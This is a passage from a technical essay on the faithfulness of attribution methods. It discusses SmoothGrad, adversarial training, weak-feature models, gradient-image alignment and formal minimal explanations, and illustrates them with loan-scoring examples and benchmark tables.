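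### Stability gained by smoothing

Stability is arguably at least evidence of faithfulness. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that, without robustness, several conflicting interpretations can fit the same behaviour, so robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones. This argument is plausible when the instability comes from the explanation method, for example from too few random samples. It is much less plausible when the model itself changes its behaviour between two nearby inputs, as $\max(x_1, x_2)$ does where the two features are equal.

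SmoothGrad can make attributions more stable but less accurate at the input being explained. Swapping the two values in $(1.01, 1.00)$ flips the gradient of that function from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, SmoothGrad gives about $(0.53, 0.47)$ before the swap and $(0.47, 0.53)$ after it, so the total change in the attribution falls from 2 to about 0.11. But at the first input, SmoothGrad gives $x_2$ almost half the credit. This is a fair summary of the neighbourhood but a poor description of the model at that point, where a tiny change in $x_2$ has no effect on the output.

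Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that SmoothGrad can become less faithful as it becomes more robust. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) reports a similar trade-off for stability across training runs with different random choices. Stronger smoothing made the maps differ less between runs but moved them further from the original gradient.

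Adversarial training seems to escape the trade-off because it doesn't alter the attribution method. Tan and Tian also argue that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model automatically has robust explanations. Chen, in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, finds instead that the two are decoupled. The previous section's function with a tiny, rapid ripple supports Chen's finding for gradients, because its output is robust but its gradient is not. The measurements in that section suggest that adversarial training usually improves stability, but by amounts that vary too much to treat stability as automatic.

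Other forms of robustness don't guarantee faithfulness either. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studies training methods that use explanations to discourage image classifiers from relying on shortcuts, such as a background that correlates with the class. One method made the classifier more robust to changes in the shortcut and more reliant on the foreground, but lowered the fidelity of its explanations. The experiments didn't involve adversarial perturbations, so they are only indirect evidence about adversarially trained networks.

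### An explanation of a different classifier

Adversarial training produces a new network, and a sparser attribution map may describe that network well, but it doesn't show what the original network was doing. For example, if a bank used a naturally trained model to refuse an applicant, it could not explain the refusal by adversarially training a second model and explaining that model's output.

The noise in the old network's map may also be accurate. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that grainy gradients reflect a network's real reliance on sharp, fine-grained variation. They measure graininess by expected frequency, which is high when a map varies rapidly from pixel to pixel. When they trained networks with a smoothed ReLU, the gradients had a lower expected frequency, and more smoothing lowered it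 further on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Methods like SmoothGrad leave the network unchanged and in effect explain a smoother surrogate.

The 2025 paper calls the difference in expected frequency between the original and the surrogate the "explanation gap". A large gap is a warning sign, but a small gap is only weak evidence that the maps highlight the right pixels, because shifting a whole map ten pixels to the right, with wraparound at the edge, makes it highlight the wrong pixels without changing its expected frequency.

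Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give the usual reply to the changed-model objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that natural training makes networks rely on features that predict the label well but that an adversary can easily flip. People find such features meaningless, so a faithful explanation of the network has to look meaningless too. Chalasani and colleagues quote them as saying that explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful "cannot be pursued independently from the training of the models themselves".

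This reply is convincing for a model that nobody has deployed yet. A bank may choose a model partly because its decisions are easy to explain, just as it may choose a short scorecard over a large network. It then has to consider how much accuracy it would lose. The losses that Chalasani and colleagues reported were mostly small, but losses are often large at the perturbation budgets common in robustness research. In the comparison by Nourelahi and colleagues, ResNet-50 classified 76.15% of ImageNet images correctly after natural training and 56.25% after adversarial training. The natural network was therefore right and the robust one wrong on at least 19.9% of the images. For those images, a clear attribution map of the robust network can help find its errors, but it can't explain how the natural network got the answer right.

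Training one network on both natural and adversarial images, as AdvProp does, may offer a compromise. A ResNet-50 trained with AdvProp using one attack step reached 77.31% accuracy, slightly more than the naturally trained network. AdvProp networks localized objects better than the natural network but worse than the robust one. Nourelahi and colleagues therefore recommend AdvProp over natural training. The localization scores don't measure whether AdvProp also makes attributions sparser or more faithful.

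### Models that use many weak features

For some models, the correct explanation is long. If a bank scores an applicant by averaging 100 features with equal attributions, a list of ten reasons is accurate but leaves out nine tenths of the score.

Adversarial training can produce a model with a shorter correct explanation, but it can also make the model less accurate. A variant of a dataset from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this tradeoff. It has one strong feature, which is 1 or −1 and agrees with the label 95% of the time, and 100 weak features, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other. All the features are independent given the label. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 62% of the time, but together the weak features predict it almost perfectly.

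The best logistic regression model gives the strong feature a weight of 2.94 and each weak feature a weight of 0.6. For an average positive example on which the strong feature is right, the weak features together contribute 18 to the score and the strong one contributes 2.94, so an explanation that includes only the strong feature omits 86% of the score. Adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 0.4 removes all the weak features, because their strength of 0.3 is below the budget.

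| | Natural training | Adversarial training, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Features used | 101 | 1 |
| Accuracy on unaltered data | 99.95% | 95% |
| Accuracy under attack | 23% | 95% |

The second model's attribution has a Gini index of 0.99 and is perfectly faithful to that model, but it would be badly wrong as an explanation of the first. The second model also makes errors on 1 in 20 unaltered examples, compared with 1 in 2,000 for the first. Whether it is preferable depends on how likely an attack is and how useful a one-line explanation would be.

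How much an explanation may leave out also depends on its purpose. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses as its case study the notices in which lenders explain why they refused credit, generated by a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed. It argues that the choice of a faithfulness test should be justified by the form of the explanation, the rules about what the lender must disclose, and the purposes of disclosure. The few largest contributions may be enough for an applicant who wants to know what to improve. An auditor looking for any use of a forbidden variable needs a test that penalises false negatives, because a concise list could omit that variable.

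### Gradients that resemble the image

Robust networks' saliency maps appeal largely because of how they look. Tsipras and colleagues observed that the loss gradients of naturally trained networks look like noise to people, while those of adversarially trained networks line up with visible features of the image, such as edges. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) measures this resemblance as the alignment between image and gradient and relates it to the image's distance from the decision boundary.

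For a linear score $w\cdot x$, the relation is exact. The Euclidean distance from $x$ to the boundary is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_2} = \|x\|_2\,|\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the input and the weight vector, which is also the gradient. For a given input, a larger distance to the boundary therefore requires a gradient that points more nearly along the input. Etmann and colleagues found that the relation also appears in neural networks but that their non-linearity weakens it.

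The loan example shows why such alignment is different from faithfulness. The applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.8 has an input vector of length 1. With weights $(3, -1)$, the cosine between the gradient and the input is about 0.32, so the two are poorly aligned, yet the gradient describes the model exactly. With weights $(0.6, 0.8)$, the gradient equals the input, and the distance to the boundary rises from 0.32 to 1. But this second model counts debt in an applicant's favor. Its gradient is just as faithful as the first model's, and it matches the input better only because the weights are different.

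An attribution can also resemble the image without depending on the model. A filter that traces the edges in a photograph produces a clean outline of a dog whether the classifier relies on the dog, the lawn or a watermark. Students' ratings of robust networks' maps have a similar limitation, because the students judged whether a map looked informative and could not check it against the network. Localization tests compare the map with a box around the object instead, but they still assume that the network uses the object. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a correct map will fail the test because it highlights the water.

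### Small explanations with a guarantee

Brevity means something different for formal explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of features such that, if they keep their values, no permitted change to the other features can alter the predicted class. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that fidelity is then a hard constraint, so explanations can be compared only by size. An explanation is minimal if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee, and minimum if no other explanation is smaller.

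For a linear score under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, a set $X$ is an explanation exactly when the features outside it can't use up the margin:

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i\notin X}|w_i| < y\,w\cdot x$$

The applicant's score is 1.0, the weights are $(3,-1)$, and the bank approves positive scores. If each feature can change by up to 0.3, changing income alone can lower the score by at most 0.9, and changing debt alone by at most 0.3. Neither change reverses the approval, but making both can, because together they lower the score by up to 1.2. Holding either feature fixed is therefore enough to guarantee approval, so {income} and {debt} are both minimal explanations. Debt qualifies even though income has three times as much effect per unit, so membership in a minimal explanation does not measure a feature's importance.

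The definition also rules out explanations that are too short. Suppose the model that averages 100 features accepts an input when the average exceeds 0.5. If every feature equals 1 and each may change to any value between 0 and 1, an explanation needs 51 features, and any 51 will do. An attribution method can reach a Gini index of 0.9 on this model with made-up scores, but no method can prove that ten features are enough.

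These sets are hard to find in a neural network because, as in the loan example, letting several features vary together can change the predicted class even when letting any one of them vary alone does not. Testing features one by one is slow, and the result depends on the order. FAME instead computes linear upper bounds on how far each rival class's score can exceed the predicted class's score. These bounds give the most that each feature could contribute to a change of class. FAME frees a batch of features if their combined worst-case contributions still leave every bound at or below zero, then computes tighter bounds and tries to free more. Because the bounds can be loose, it may keep unnecessary features, which a slower exact solver can remove.

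Boumazouza and colleagues compared this combined procedure with VeriX+, an earlier exact method, on two classifiers of digits and two of traffic signs. The averages cover only images whose predictions were not already robust within the budget.

| Network | Budget | Features, VeriX+ | Features, FAME with VeriX+ | Seconds, VeriX+ | Seconds, FAME with VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.05 | 280 | 224 | 14 | 14 |
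| MNIST, convolutional | 0.05 | 160 | 114 | 57 | 34 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 0.01 | 313 | 333 | 56 | 9 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 0.01 | 338 | 322 | 185 | 138 |

The explanations became smaller for three of the four networks, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe the reduction as consistent. The smallest average size was 114 of 784 pixels, which is still far too many for a person to read as a list of reasons. The guarantee also holds only for changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, and extending it to larger changes would generally require keeping more pixels fixed.

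Robust training should shorten these explanations because, in the linear condition, a larger margin or a smaller $\|w\|_1$ lets more features vary freely. If the loan applicant's budget is 0.2 instead of 0.3, the two features together can lower the score by at most 0.8 points, so the empty set is already an explanation. That explanation proves that the approval is safe from small changes, but it does not show whether income or debt led to it.
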